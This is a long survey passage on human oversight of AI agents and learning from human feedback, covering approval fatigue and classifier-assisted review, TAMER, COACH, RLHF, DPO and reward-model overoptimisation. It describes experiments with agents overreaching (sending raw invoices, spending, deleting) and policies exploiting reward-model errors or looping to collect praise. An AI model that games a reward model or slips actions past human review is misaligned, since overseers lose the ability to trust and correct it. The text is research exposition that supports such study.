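If rarity is a large part of the problem, people should review fewer actions, with a higher share of dangerous ones, and a classifier can select them. Suppose that 10 of an agent's 10,000 actions are dangerous. With the error rates that Anthropic reported, its classifier would flag about 40 harmless actions and 8 dangerous ones. One in six of the flagged actions would be dangerous, compared with one in a thousand overall, and someone who reviewed only the flagged actions could spend about 200 times as long on each.

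In practice, Claude Code relies on people even less than this. A blocked agent first looks for a safer approach, and the software returns to manual approval only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. No person would review the two dangerous actions that the classifier missed. Bainbridge described the same problem in factories, where operators who rely on an alarm are unlikely to notice when it stops working.

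Showing people a higher share of bad requests may also not be enough. For one group in Yan's experiment, a model handled routine actions and passed on ten for review, seven of which were overreach. This group blocked 54% of the overreach, no better than the 60% blocked by people who reviewed all 18 actions. But people spent only about two minutes making decisions in the whole session, too little to test fatigue.

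A third group set standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They did worst, blocking about 40%. The rules settled little in advance because people chose "ask" for 114 of the 140, and they then approved two-thirds of the overreach they were asked about. Yan added people to this group after the random assignment had ended, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

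Reviewing whole plans looks more promising. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans that Claude proposes, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This shows that people engage with plans, but not that they catch more dangers, since they may reject a plan for being slow, ugly or different from what they had in mind. An agent can also depart from a plan after approval, yet Mitchell and colleagues cite interviews in which experienced developers treated the plan as a reliable guide to what the agent would do. Approving a plan therefore protects people only if something checks that the agent follows it.

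Reviewing several steps together can reveal harm that no single step shows. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user asks an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file, and several steps later asks to send that file to the auditor. This final request looks fine because the recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary. People who saw a conventional prompt approved 55% of unsafe requests. Adding the user's original instructions and a full log of the agent's steps cut this to 32.5%. A statement of the combined consequence, such as "the attachment was built from raw invoice rows", brought it to 24.2%, though this last improvement could be due to chance. People also took twice as long over each decision as with the conventional prompt, 33 seconds instead of 16, and refused slightly more legitimate requests. These drawbacks are acceptable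 for a few important decisions a day, but not for hundreds.

Another remedy is to plant known errors and check whether the reviewer catches them, as airports do by adding images of weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags. Mitchell and colleagues suggest giving reviewers who miss planted errors a break or retraining. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, found that planted targets also improve detection of real ones, apparently by making people expect more of them. But the benefit was largely limited to targets that resembled the planted ones, so planting obvious deletions might not help a reviewer much in spotting a subtle leak.

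Mitchell and colleagues also recommend breaks, rotation between tasks, and regular practice without AI. They answer the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, by arguing that judging a page of results is much easier than following an agent through a long series of actions. Wu and colleagues cite some evidence of adaptation, however. Usage records show that experienced Claude Code users switch on automatic approval more often but also interrupt the agent more often. These users may be watching the agent instead of routinely clicking to approve its actions, which could be an improvement if they interrupt at the right moments.

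Requiring a person to approve an action is most justified when nobody can undo it. An agent's edit to a file under version control is easy to reverse, so a person can review it afterwards, but deleting a production database may be irreversible. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, and 65% of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey wanted the agent to check with them before it changed critical, production or security-sensitive code. Such requests should be rare enough that someone who still does similar work by hand can spend a few minutes on each.

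## Learning from praise and criticism

In *evaluative feedback*, a person praises, criticises or scores what the learner has just done, whereas a person approving actions has to decide before they happen. Researchers in this field usually call the evaluator the trainer. The trainer needs only a couple of buttons and doesn't have to be able to do the task. For example, many people who couldn't fly a helicopter can tell when a computer is flying one badly.

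Feeding such scores to a reinforcement learner as rewards often fails, because people don't give praise in the way a reward-maximising algorithm requires.

### A dog that never reaches the door

Suppose a virtual dog stands one step from the door of a house, where the exercise ends. Its trainer gives +1 for every step towards the door and −0.5 for every step away. Going in earns 1, and then there is nothing more to earn. Stepping back and then forward again earns a net 0.5, and the dog can do it as often as it likes. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, which makes each later reward worth slightly less, repeating this for ever is worth

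(−0.5 + 0.99 × 1) / (1 − 0.99²) ≈ 24.6

A learner that maximises total reward will therefore stay outside unless the door earns it more than 24.6. Researchers call such a loop a *positive reward cycle*. The trainer could break it by punishing the step back as heavily as they praise the step forward.

People often give feedback that would reward a learner for going in circles. In *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2015) had 39 people train 24 virtual dogs to walk along a path to a house without entering the garden. Each dog made a single move, and the person responded on a scale from a mild shock (−1) to a few treats (+1). The researchers added up the responses around a six-step loop that went along the path and back through the garden. The total averaged +1.20 and was positive for 36 of the 39 people, so a dog could keep gaining reward by repeating the loop.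 About nine in ten said a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing at all, so they knew enough to see the problem. Many also praised any step that stayed on the path, even one leading away from the house, which would let a dog earn praise by pacing back and forth.

In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) repeated the experiment with 80 more people. Half could respond only with physical consequences such as treats and shocks, and half only with words. Positive cycles appeared in the feedback of 36 out of 40 people in the first group and 35 out of 40 in the second. People seem to use even treats mainly to tell the learner that an action was right.

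In *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, Knox and Stone (2014) took feedback from 19 people who had trained a simulated car to climb a hill. They built a model of each person's feedback and had a new learner maximise the total feedback the model predicted, without discounting future feedback. All 19 learners did as badly as the task allowed, and the five that Knox and Stone watched were going round in circles. People's generosity with praise makes this worse. Of 46 trainers in two earlier experiments, 45 gave more praise than criticism, including some whose Tetris players could hardly clear a line.

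One remedy is to make the learner short-sighted by lowering γ. In the example above, going through the door is the better choice once γ is below about 0.82. Another is to send the learner back to the start when it reaches the goal, so that finishing leads to more praise instead of ending it. Knox and Stone found that this worked in a small maze, even with γ at 0.99. Learners with that setting also learned something about the goal itself. When the researchers blocked the usual route, 9 of the 19 successful ones found another way, and none of those with γ below 0.9 did. But this depended on recalculating the value of every position many times a second. Far fewer learners succeeded with a planning method that mostly updates nearby positions, which is more like the methods that large tasks require.

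### TAMER

The best-known short-sighted method is TAMER ("Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement"), which Knox and Stone (2009) describe in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*. It learns a function Ĥ(s, a) that predicts the trainer's feedback on action a in state s. At each time step, the program does the following:

1. Read h, the total feedback since the previous step.
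2. If h is not zero, compute the error h − Ĥ(s, a) for the last state and action, and adjust the model to reduce it.
3. Observe the new state and predict the feedback for each available action.
4. Take the action with the highest prediction.

The learner changes nothing when the trainer is silent, since the trainer may be looking away or may have stopped because they are satisfied. The method also needs no random exploration in many tasks. If the trainer keeps criticising an action, the learner's prediction for that action eventually falls below its prediction for another, which it then tries instead.

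TAMER gives no weight to future praise (γ = 0), so it can't learn to repeat a loop of actions to collect more of it. Instead, the trainer has to consider long-term consequences and teach the route step by step. The learner is therefore unlikely to find a better route than the one the trainer knows.

When actions follow each other quickly, the program also has to work out which one the trainer meant. TAMER uses a probability distribution over the trainer's delay to estimate how likely each recent action is to be the target, and divides the credit accordingly. For the car on the hill, which acted about every 0.15 seconds, Knox and Stone assumed that all delays between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds were equally likely. If a keypress arrives just as a step ends, that step gets no credit, because nobody reacts that fast. The step before it overlaps the window for 0.1 of the 0.4 seconds and gets 25%, and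 the two before that get 37.5% each. TAMER then compares h with the model's prediction for this weighted mixture. *Prosody as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning* (2024), which tests tone of voice as feedback, spreads credit the same way but uses a gamma distribution, so the share shrinks gradually for older actions.

Nine people trained TAMER to play Tetris, and by the third game it cleared about 66 lines per game on average. The strongest automatic methods eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines per game, but they needed thousands of games and had learned nothing in the first hundred. On the hill-climbing task, TAMER beat a standard reinforcement learner for about the first five attempts, after which a well-tuned version caught up. Human feedback thus produced decent performance quickly but was poorly suited to reaching the best performance.

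### The same step, scored differently

TAMER is easiest to justify if the function it learns is stable. Knox and Stone already suspected that it wasn't, because trainers probably expect more as the learner improves. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues tested this in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) with another virtual dog, which had to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing green ones.

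The researchers told each participant that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task. For the first two rounds, a bad dog walked straight through the green squares, an alright dog took a detour around them, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route. In the third round, every dog took the detour. On a scale from −50 to 50, the mean score for its first step was 9.8 if the dog had been bad, −18.3 if alright and −10.8 if good.

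The step was identical, so the difference came from what people believed about the dog. In *policy-dependent feedback* like this, the score reflects both how good an action is and how it compares with the learner's current behaviour. The labels may have encouraged people to make that comparison, but trainers can also judge a learner's ability without labels. In a second experiment by Ho and colleagues, 37 people trained one dog over eight simulated days, and their ratings of its ability closely matched its true ability (average correlation 0.93).

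### From the experiment to COACH

Reinforcement learning already has a quantity that behaves like this. As in HIL-SERL, Q(s, a) is the future reward from an action, here with the learner following its current policy π afterwards. The average over the actions that the policy might take is

V(s) = Σ_a π(a | s) Q(s, a)

and the *advantage* of an action is the difference:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

The route through the green squares might be worth 0, the detour 6 and the shortest permitted route 10. The detour's advantage would then be +6 for a dog that always crosses the green squares, 0 for one that always takes the detour, and −4 for one that always takes the shortest permitted route.

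Praise likewise fades as a dog improves. If the dog takes the shortest route with probability p and otherwise crosses the green squares, the advantage of the shortest route is 10 − 10p. This is 9 when p is 0.1, 1 when p is 0.9, and 0 when the dog always takes the shortest route.

MacGlashan and colleagues built an algorithm on this resemblance and called it COACH ("Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans"). A standard result says that a policy improves if its parameters θ move, on average, in the direction of Q(s, a) ∇ log π_θ(a | s). Subtracting V(s) from Q(s, a) doesn't change that average, because the probabilities of all the actions always sum to 1 and so their gradients cancel. The advantage can therefore replace Q. If the trainer's score f is an estimate of the advantage, it can go straight into the update:

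θ ← θ + α f ∇ log π_θ(a | s)

where α sets the size of the step. This is the same kind of update as Cursor Tab's, with the trainer's score in place of the reward, so silence leaves the policy alone.

TAMER, by contrast, learns to predict the score a trainer will give each action. Suppose it predicts 5 for staying still and 3 for moving forward, and the robot stays still. If the trainer gives a mild +1, TAMER lowers its prediction for staying still. The prediction could fall below 3, and the robot would then move forward despite having been rewarded for staying still. MacGlashan and colleagues produced this failure on a real robot. They used many rapid rewards to teach it to stay still when it saw a ball, and then to move forward when it saw a cylinder. When shown both, it correctly stayed still, but after they rewarded it once for this, it drove forward.

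### Correcting for slow reactions

People's feedback typically arrives 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event they are judging. The robot chose an action every 33 milliseconds, so it had taken between 6 and 24 more actions by then. COACH applies each score to the action d steps earlier. The researchers set d to 6, or about 0.2 seconds, which suits only the fastest reactions. To cover slower ones, the algorithm keeps a fading record of earlier actions, called an *eligibility trace*:

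e ← λe + ∇ log π_θ(a_{t−d} | s_{t−d})

θ ← θ + α f e

For ordinary praise and criticism, λ was 0.95, which halves an action's share of the credit about every 0.45 seconds. The trainer also had a button worth +4, for which λ was 0.9999. Credit then took nearly four minutes to halve, so one press could reward a long sequence of actions.

The robot learned five behaviours with COACH, each in under two minutes, but only the three simpler ones with TAMER. For one of the two harder behaviours, the trainer taught the robot to follow a ball, used the ball to lead it to a cylinder, and pressed the +4 button to reward it. After that, the robot went to the cylinder without being led. The trainer was one of the researchers, so this doesn't show that a novice could do the same.

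### What the proof assumes

MacGlashan and colleagues prove that COACH converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change can improve. The proof assumes that the trainer's scores equal Q or the advantage on average. To meet this assumption, a real trainer would have to know how the learner currently behaves, foresee the long-term effects of each action, and score actions on a consistent scale.

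The dog experiment supports this assumption only in part. If scores matched the advantage, a dog that repeated its usual detour would get about 0, and a good dog that slipped back to the detour would get the lowest score. But the first dog got −18.3, although the gap between the two was not statistically significant. Perhaps people were annoyed that it had ignored two rounds of criticism. In the eight-day experiment, praise for correct steps declined but did not fall to zero, even on days when the dog was perfect, and 24 of the 37 trainers still produced a positive cycle at the end. So people's feedback depends on the learner's policy, but the advantage describes that feedback only roughly.

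In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) considered how COACH handles two other kinds of feedback: an immediate reward for each step, and a 1 for the right action with 0 for any other. They conclude that COACH can converge to a poor policy with either kind because it leaves out the discount factor, γ. In their example, going left earns 4 and then 10, while going right earns 10 immediately. Left is better only if γ is above 0.6, but COACH favours left whatever the value of γ.

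E-COACH, a version of COACH, multiplies the update at step t of an episode by γᵗ, and it provably converges under both kinds of feedback and under advantage feedback. But the proof for right-or-wrong feedback assumes that points are summed over an endless run. If the task ends at a door, a far-sighted learner can still collect more points by repeatedly stepping back (0 points) and forward (1 point) than by going through the door. The analysis also assumes perfectly consistent trainers.

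### Old scores go out of date

If feedback depends on the learner's current policy, a stored score may be outdated because the policy has since changed. Praise for the detour was useful when the dog was trampling the green squares. Replaying that praise after the dog has found the shortest route would teach it to perform worse.

Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, ran into a version of this problem. They extended COACH to neural networks, which learn better if they can train on each piece of feedback many times. Their system stores short stretches of behaviour, each ending in a score, and weights every old action by

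π_now(a | s) / π_then(a | s)

The formula corrects for how often the learner now chooses the action, but not for how the trainer would now judge it. If the probability of a praised action has risen from 0.2 to 0.8, the formula multiplies the old praise by four, even though the trainer would probably now give less.

The method still worked well on two simple tasks in the game Minecraft. Two of the researchers used it to teach an agent to walk to a gold block and to patrol a room, in 10 to 15 minutes each and with fewer than 100 feedback signals. Replaying old feedback sometimes made the patrolling agent briefly forget what it had learned, but it nearly always recovered. The comparison method was a neural-network version of TAMER that Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Deep TAMER*. Agents trained with it sometimes forgot permanently.

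Anyone who keeps scores for later use should therefore record which version of the learner received them, and give recent scores more weight. The kind of learner people were training also matters. The 19 models that failed on the hill came from feedback that had trained TAMER successfully, but the scores became harmful when a far-sighted learner reused them.

### Current uses

Recent robotics research tends to use praise and criticism to speed up learning from another reward, but other signals can do this with fewer labels. In *CueLearner*, Schiavi, Cramariuc and colleagues (2025) compared good-or-bad scores with hints such as "more to the left" as ways to guide a reinforcement learner's exploration. The scores needed about five times as many labels as the hints in a billiards game and almost ten times as many in a task where a four-legged robot walked to a target. A program gave the feedback,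 so the comparison did not include the effects of human fatigue or rising standards.

Other researchers are trying to make feedback easier to give. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (Poole and Lee, 2021) reviews systems that read feedback from brain activity. When a person sees a mistake, electrodes on the scalp can pick up a characteristic response within half a second, without the person pressing anything. These signals are noisy, though, and a program has to separate them from other brain activity.

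Chat products collect thumbs-up ratings, and Cursor trains Tab on whether programmers accept its suggestions. Cursor collects new accept-or-reject data after each update, which limits the problem of outdated scores. But the reward for an accepted suggestion is fixed, while programmers may become harder to please as Tab improves. The acceptance rate could then fall even if the suggestions are as good as before.

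## Learning from comparisons between outputs

A trainer who scores every step a virtual dog takes has to keep a scale in mind, and that scale shifts as the dog improves. If the trainer instead compares two attempts side by side, they only have to say which is better. A trainer who has become stricter would judge both attempts more harshly by the same amount, so the answer should stay the same.

People also use rating scales differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), experts made aesthetic judgements by scoring from 1 to 5 and by comparing pairs. One expert's average score was 2.30 and another's was 3.65, and the share of scores at the extremes (1 or 5) ranged from 10% to 81%. Comparisons produced rankings somewhat closer to the group's consensus, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.92 for individual experts, against 0.71 to 0.87 for scores. Comparing can also be faster. In *To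 Rate or Not To Rate* (2021), people judging computer-generated gestures finished each page about six seconds faster when they compared than when they rated. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight people judging image captions were faster and more consistent when they compared.

The disadvantage is that a comparison contains nothing about absolute quality. Two terrible answers produce a winner just as two excellent ones do.

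### Turning choices into scores

A reinforcement learner needs a number for each output. The usual way to get one from a collection of choices is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each output has a hidden score r, and that a person chooses output A over output B with probability

P(A beats B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. A lead of 1 gives A a 73% chance of winning, a lead of 2 gives 88%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding 100 to every score doesn't change the probabilities. Elo ratings in chess work in much the same way, using the difference between two players' ratings to estimate the chance that one beats the other.

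A reward model is a neural network that computes r for any output. To fit it, software adjusts the network's parameters to minimise the average of

−log σ(r_w − r_l), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

over all the comparisons. Here r_w is the score of the output that the person chose and r_l is the score of the other one. If the network puts the winner 1 point ahead, the loss is 0.31. If it puts the winner 1 point behind, the loss is 1.31, and the update pushes the scores apart almost three times as hard. The gap doesn't grow for ever, because people don't always agree. If 73 people out of 100 choose A, the loss is lowest when A is about 1 point ahead.

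### The original loop

*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* combined this model with modern neural networks in 2017. Three processes ran at the same time:

1. The policy controlled a simulated robot or played an Atari game, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm updated it to earn more of the reward that the reward model predicted.
2. Software took pairs of clips, each 1 to 2 seconds long, from this behaviour. A person said which clip was better, that they were equally good, or that it was impossible to compare them.
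3. The reward model trained on all the comparisons collected so far, and its new version went back to the first process.

A clip's score was the sum of the predicted rewards for its steps. The researchers also allowed for a 10% chance that the person had answered at random, because people occasionally make mistakes even when one clip is obviously better.

Contractors took 3 to 5 seconds per comparison and made 700 for each robot task and 5,500 for each game, which meant between half an hour and five hours of work. The clips they judged made up less than 1% of the agents' experience, but on the robot tasks this was enough for the agents to nearly match those trained on the true reward. Results on Atari were uneven. In the racing game Enduro, people gave credit for any progress towards passing other cars, and the agent did better than one trained the same way on the game's score. In Qbert,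 the agent never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing to judge. The researchers themselves also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips without writing a formula for a good backflip, using 900 comparisons and less than an hour of their time.

Requests for comparisons continued throughout training, but their rate halved each time the number of steps doubled. The endless volleys in Pong came from a version that requested all the comparisons at the start. In that test, a program answered in place of people and always chose the clip with the higher true score, so human error can't have caused the failure.

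### How the loop reached language models

The language-model version, *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), became widely known through InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 trained to follow instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe three steps:

1. About 40 contractors wrote good answers, and GPT-3 trained to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts.
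2. For each of 33,000 prompts, a contractor ranked between four and nine of the models' outputs. A reward model with 6 billion parameters trained on these rankings.
3. A reinforcement-learning algorithm called PPO trained the imitating model on 31,000 prompts with no human labels, using the reward model's scores.

Ranking saves time, since putting nine outputs in order yields 36 comparisons. But these comparisons overlap heavily, and when the researchers shuffled them into the dataset as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted after a single pass. Putting all the comparisons from a prompt in the same update solved the problem.

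The reward in the third step was

r(x, y) − β log [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ]

where x is the prompt, y is the output, π is the policy and π_ref is the model from the first step. The second term penalises the policy for making an output much more probable than it was before. Averaged over the policy's outputs, the logarithm is the *KL divergence*, a standard measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point.

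About 85% of the time, the contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT's answers to those of the original GPT-3. They even preferred the answers of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original, which had 175 billion.

Ouyang and colleagues point out that the second and third steps can alternate indefinitely, with people ranking the newest policy's outputs each time. In practice, most of their rankings were of outputs from models trained only by imitation. During the third step, a frozen reward model scored the policy's new outputs, and people gave no further rankings.

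### Training without a reward model

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) removed the reward model as well. The method, known as DPO, starts from the same goal as RLHF, which is to maximise reward minus β times the KL divergence. This problem has an exact solution:

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log [ π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ] + β log Z(x)

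So any policy corresponds to a reward function for which it would be the best policy. Z(x) is impractical to compute, because it sums over every possible output. But it is the same for both outputs in a pair, and the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between their scores, so Z(x) cancels. The loss becomes

−log σ( β log [π(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)] )

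and the policy can train on it directly, as if sorting pairs into winners and losers.

With β at 0.1, for instance, a 73% preference requires the two logarithms to differ by 10. The policy could achieve this by making the winner about 148 times as probable as before and the loser about 1/148 as probable. For answers of 200 tokens (words or parts of words), that is a change of only about 2.5% per token.

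DPO needs no new outputs during training and nobody to judge them. It can therefore run entirely on a file of old comparisons. Researchers later put fresh outputs back in, which gave the word "online" two meanings:

| Method | Outputs it trains on | Who or what judges them |
|---|---|---|
| The original loop | The current policy's | A reward model that people's new comparisons keep up to date |
| RLHF with a frozen reward model | The current policy's | A reward model trained on old comparisons |
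| Offline DPO | A fixed set | People or models, before training |
| Iterative or online DPO | The current policy's, or a recent version's | Usually a frozen reward model, sometimes new human comparisons |

Most studies that favour "online" training tested fresh outputs with a frozen judge. Only some tested fresh judgements.

### When the predicted score rises and the true score falls

A frozen reward model is an imperfect copy of people's judgement, and a learner that trains on it for long enough will exploit its mistakes, which is called *overoptimisation*. To measure this, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, needed far more judgements than they could afford to buy, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They had the gold model label 100,000 comparisons and trained smaller reward models on 90,000 of them. They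 then trained a policy on a small model's scores and used the gold model to measure how good the policy's outputs were.

The small model's score kept rising. The gold score rose at first, peaked and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues found that these curves fitted the gold score well:

- Picking the best of n outputs: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

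In these curves, α and β are constants that depend on the reward model, and this β is unrelated to the penalty above. In best-of-n, the learner generates n outputs and keeps the one with the highest predicted score. If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the true score peaks at d = 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 outputs. By d = 4, or roughly 24 million outputs, all of the improvement is gone.

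One source of error is ordinary noise. An output with a very high predicted score is probably good, but noise has probably also raised its score, so the true gain is smaller than predicted. Under simple assumptions about the noise, though, the true score would still keep rising. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true score mainly to a second kind of error, which occurs on outputs unlike any in the reward model's training data. A reward model trained only on comparisons in which the longer answer was better may keep giving higher scores to longer answers well past the point where length helps.

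Larger reward models and more comparisons both delayed the fall in the true score. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. In these experiments, the KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training early and didn't improve the true score at any given distance from the starting model, although the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings. They also treated the gold model's scores as the truth, so their curves don't account for outputs that score well by misleading the judge.

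Overoptimisation also occurs in methods that don't train a separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* left open whether its method (DPO) would overoptimise, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that it does. With GPT-4's verdicts as the measure of quality, DPO and similar methods follow the same kind of curve as reinforcement learning.

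More comparisons help, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. The best achievable improvement grew roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the designers allow. They should therefore let the policy move further only in proportion to the logarithm of M. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles the logarithm, so it raises the achievable gain by a factor of only about 1.4. The proof assumes that whoever picks the pairs does so without any information about which outputs are good. In a loop, earlier answers influence which outputs people see next, so this limit needn't apply.

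### What fresh comparisons add

If the true score falls because outputs have moved away from the reward model's training data, the natural remedy is to have people compare some of the new outputs and train the reward model again. Gao and colleagues used their curve to estimate the benefit. If training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, then each round adds (d/k)(α − β log(d/k)), and the total is

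R = d(α − β log d + β log k)

With α = 1, β = 0.3 and d = 10, one round gives a true score of 3.1, two rounds give 5.2 and four give 7.3. Each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount, so going from eight rounds to sixteen adds only as much as going from one to two. Fresh comparisons don't reduce the loss from ordinary noise, which affects α. The estimate assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that distances add up, but the researchers tested neither assumption.

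In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) observed that their frozen preference model became less and less accurate at judging a policy's outputs as the policy trained.

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (2026), Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the effect of collecting fresh judgements during training. They trained a 9-billion-parameter model on choices between pairs of its answers. The offline version collected every choice on the starting model's answers, while the online versions updated both the reward model and the policy after each batch of 64 choices. The best online version used 100 small networks to estimate how uncertain the reward model was. It generated 16 answers to each prompt and requested a choice between the two for which the networks' predictions differed most. With fewer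 than 20,000 choices, it matched the offline version trained on 200,000 choices.

That tenfold saving comes from both collecting fresh comparisons and choosing pairs better. Online training with random pairs also clearly beat offline training, but by less. Choosing pairs helped here, whereas random selection was hard to beat in the experiments by Oh and colleagues. The rater was simulated by a larger model whose choices followed the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, and real people's choices may fit it less well. Asghari and colleagues project a thousandfold saving at a million choices, but this is an extrapolation, because they had only 200,000 training prompts.

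During online training, earlier versions improved for a while and then collapsed. Adding a small positive constant to every training signal prevented this without slowing learning.

### Fresh outputs with an old judge

Tang and colleagues gave online and offline methods the same comparisons and the same loss function. The online method reached a higher peak on all four of their tasks, though both eventually overoptimised. It isn't obvious why fresh outputs should help when the judge has learned from the same comparisons, since processing a dataset can't add information to it.

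They then saved all the outputs and judgements from an online run, shuffled them, and used them for offline training. On three of the four tasks this helped little, so the advantage of online training didn't come simply from seeing a wider range of outputs. A small amount of shuffling did no harm. Pairs generated by the final, much stronger policy were no better, and an offline learner trained on them improved only slightly on its starting point. The outputs seem to need to be close to what the learner would produce at that moment.

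Offline training also made the policies better at telling winning answers from losing ones in the fixed dataset but, oddly, made the winning answers less probable. The loss permits this as long as the losing answers' probability falls faster. The removed probability has to go to other outputs, which nobody has compared.

A second explanation is that judging an answer can be simpler than writing one. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) argues that a reward model can then learn a fairly simple rule from the comparisons, which narrows the search to policies that do well under such rules. DPO has to search among all policies. Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) report evidence for this explanation in *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, where a separate reward model judged new outputs more accurately than a DPO policy trained from the same starting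 network on the same comparisons. They used such a model to replace each win or loss in the fixed dataset with an estimated probability, then trained offline on those probabilities. This performed about as well as iterative DPO and took about 42% less training time. Part of the apparent advantage of fresh outputs may therefore come from having a separate reward model.

In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) varied how often they updated the model that generates outputs. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems, where software could check the answers, and separately on users' requests to a chatbot, where a frozen reward model scored the responses. The table shows accuracy on a mathematics test and the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, on a test of general helpfulness.

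| Training | Updates between refreshes | Mathematics | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.4% | 27.3% |
| Offline DPO | Never refreshed | 53.7% | 53.2% |
| Semi-online DPO | 10 | 57.2% | 81.6% |
| Online DPO | 1 | 58.7% | 83.1% |

Refreshing every 100 updates did as well on mathematics (58.9%) but was unstable for chatbot requests. These results suggest, as the shuffling test did, that outputs can be slightly out of date without much harm. If so, human judges can work through one batch of comparisons while the learner trains on the previous one.

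The gains on chatbot requests came with warning signs of overoptimisation. Answers grew longer during training because the reward model gave longer answers higher scores, so Lanchantin and colleagues corrected for length when choosing which version to keep. The mathematics score of the model trained online on chatbot requests alone also fell from 47.4% to 35.0%. A model that optimises more effectively against a fixed reward model can also lose more in areas where the reward model provides no useful signal.

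### When a fixed set is good enough

Reusing old comparisons takes little extra work, and no one has to be available during training. The saving is greatest when each output takes a long time to produce. *OffSeeker* (2026) argues this for agents that carry out long research tasks. Its designers had a model attempt each task several times, paired the two best attempts with the two worst, and trained with DPO on about 21,000 such pairs instead of generating new attempts throughout training.

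Outputs from another model can even be better training data than the learner's own. *InCo-DPO* (2025) compared training on pairs of a model's own answers with training on pairs from a much stronger model. The stronger model's answers gave better results for a model that had received little instruction training, but the learner's own answers were better for models that could already follow instructions well. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) describes a similar pattern during training, with outside pairs more useful early on and the learner's own pairs more useful later. A weak learner's two answers may both be poor, and choosing between them can't show it what a good answer looks like.

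The type of task probably matters too, but the evidence conflicts. *SIMPLEMIX* (2025) kept the algorithm the same and changed only the source of the pairs. The learner's own outputs helped mostly on tasks with right answers, such as mathematics, and made little difference on open-ended ones, such as creative writing. Lanchantin and colleagues, however, found their largest gains on chatbot requests, which are mostly open-ended. They note that their helpfulness tests include some mathematics and code, but these seem unlikely to account for a gain of 30 percentage points. The quality of the reward model and the strength of the starting model may explain more of the difference.

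A sensible plan for a limited budget is to start with existing comparisons and then have people judge the learner's own outputs in a few rounds. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes an even cheaper compromise, generating one batch of the learner's outputs before training and mixing it with older pairs. Designers who can afford continuous feedback can save people's time for the difficult cases. In *AERO* (2026), a group of reward models labels the pairs they agree on, and an expensive rater judges the rest. The policy trains on both sets of labels, but the reward models train only on the rater's, because training on their own labels would gradually corrupt them.

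## When human judgements are inconsistent

Suppose 60 people out of 100 choose a short answer and 40 choose a long one. The Bradley–Terry model gives the short answer a slightly higher score and treats the 40 votes for the long one as chance. But those 40 people may prefer long answers. The same split could also occur because annotators were tired or because the interface always put the short answer first.

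### Slips, drift, framing and disagreement

A *slip* is an isolated mistake, such as misreading a question or pressing the wrong key. Researchers look for slips by planting items with a known answer. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were, and some pairs were identical. They gave the identical pairs the maximum score in 46 of 48 judgements.

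*Drift* is a change in a person's attention or standards over time. Plotting accuracy against time reveals drift when the right answers are known. For the dataset CIFAR-10H, 2,571 crowd workers each labelled 200 images in sequence. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) describes one worker who was nearly perfect for about 120 images and then deteriorated sharply. Another passed eight of ten attention checks but declined in the second half, so such checks can miss gradual drift.

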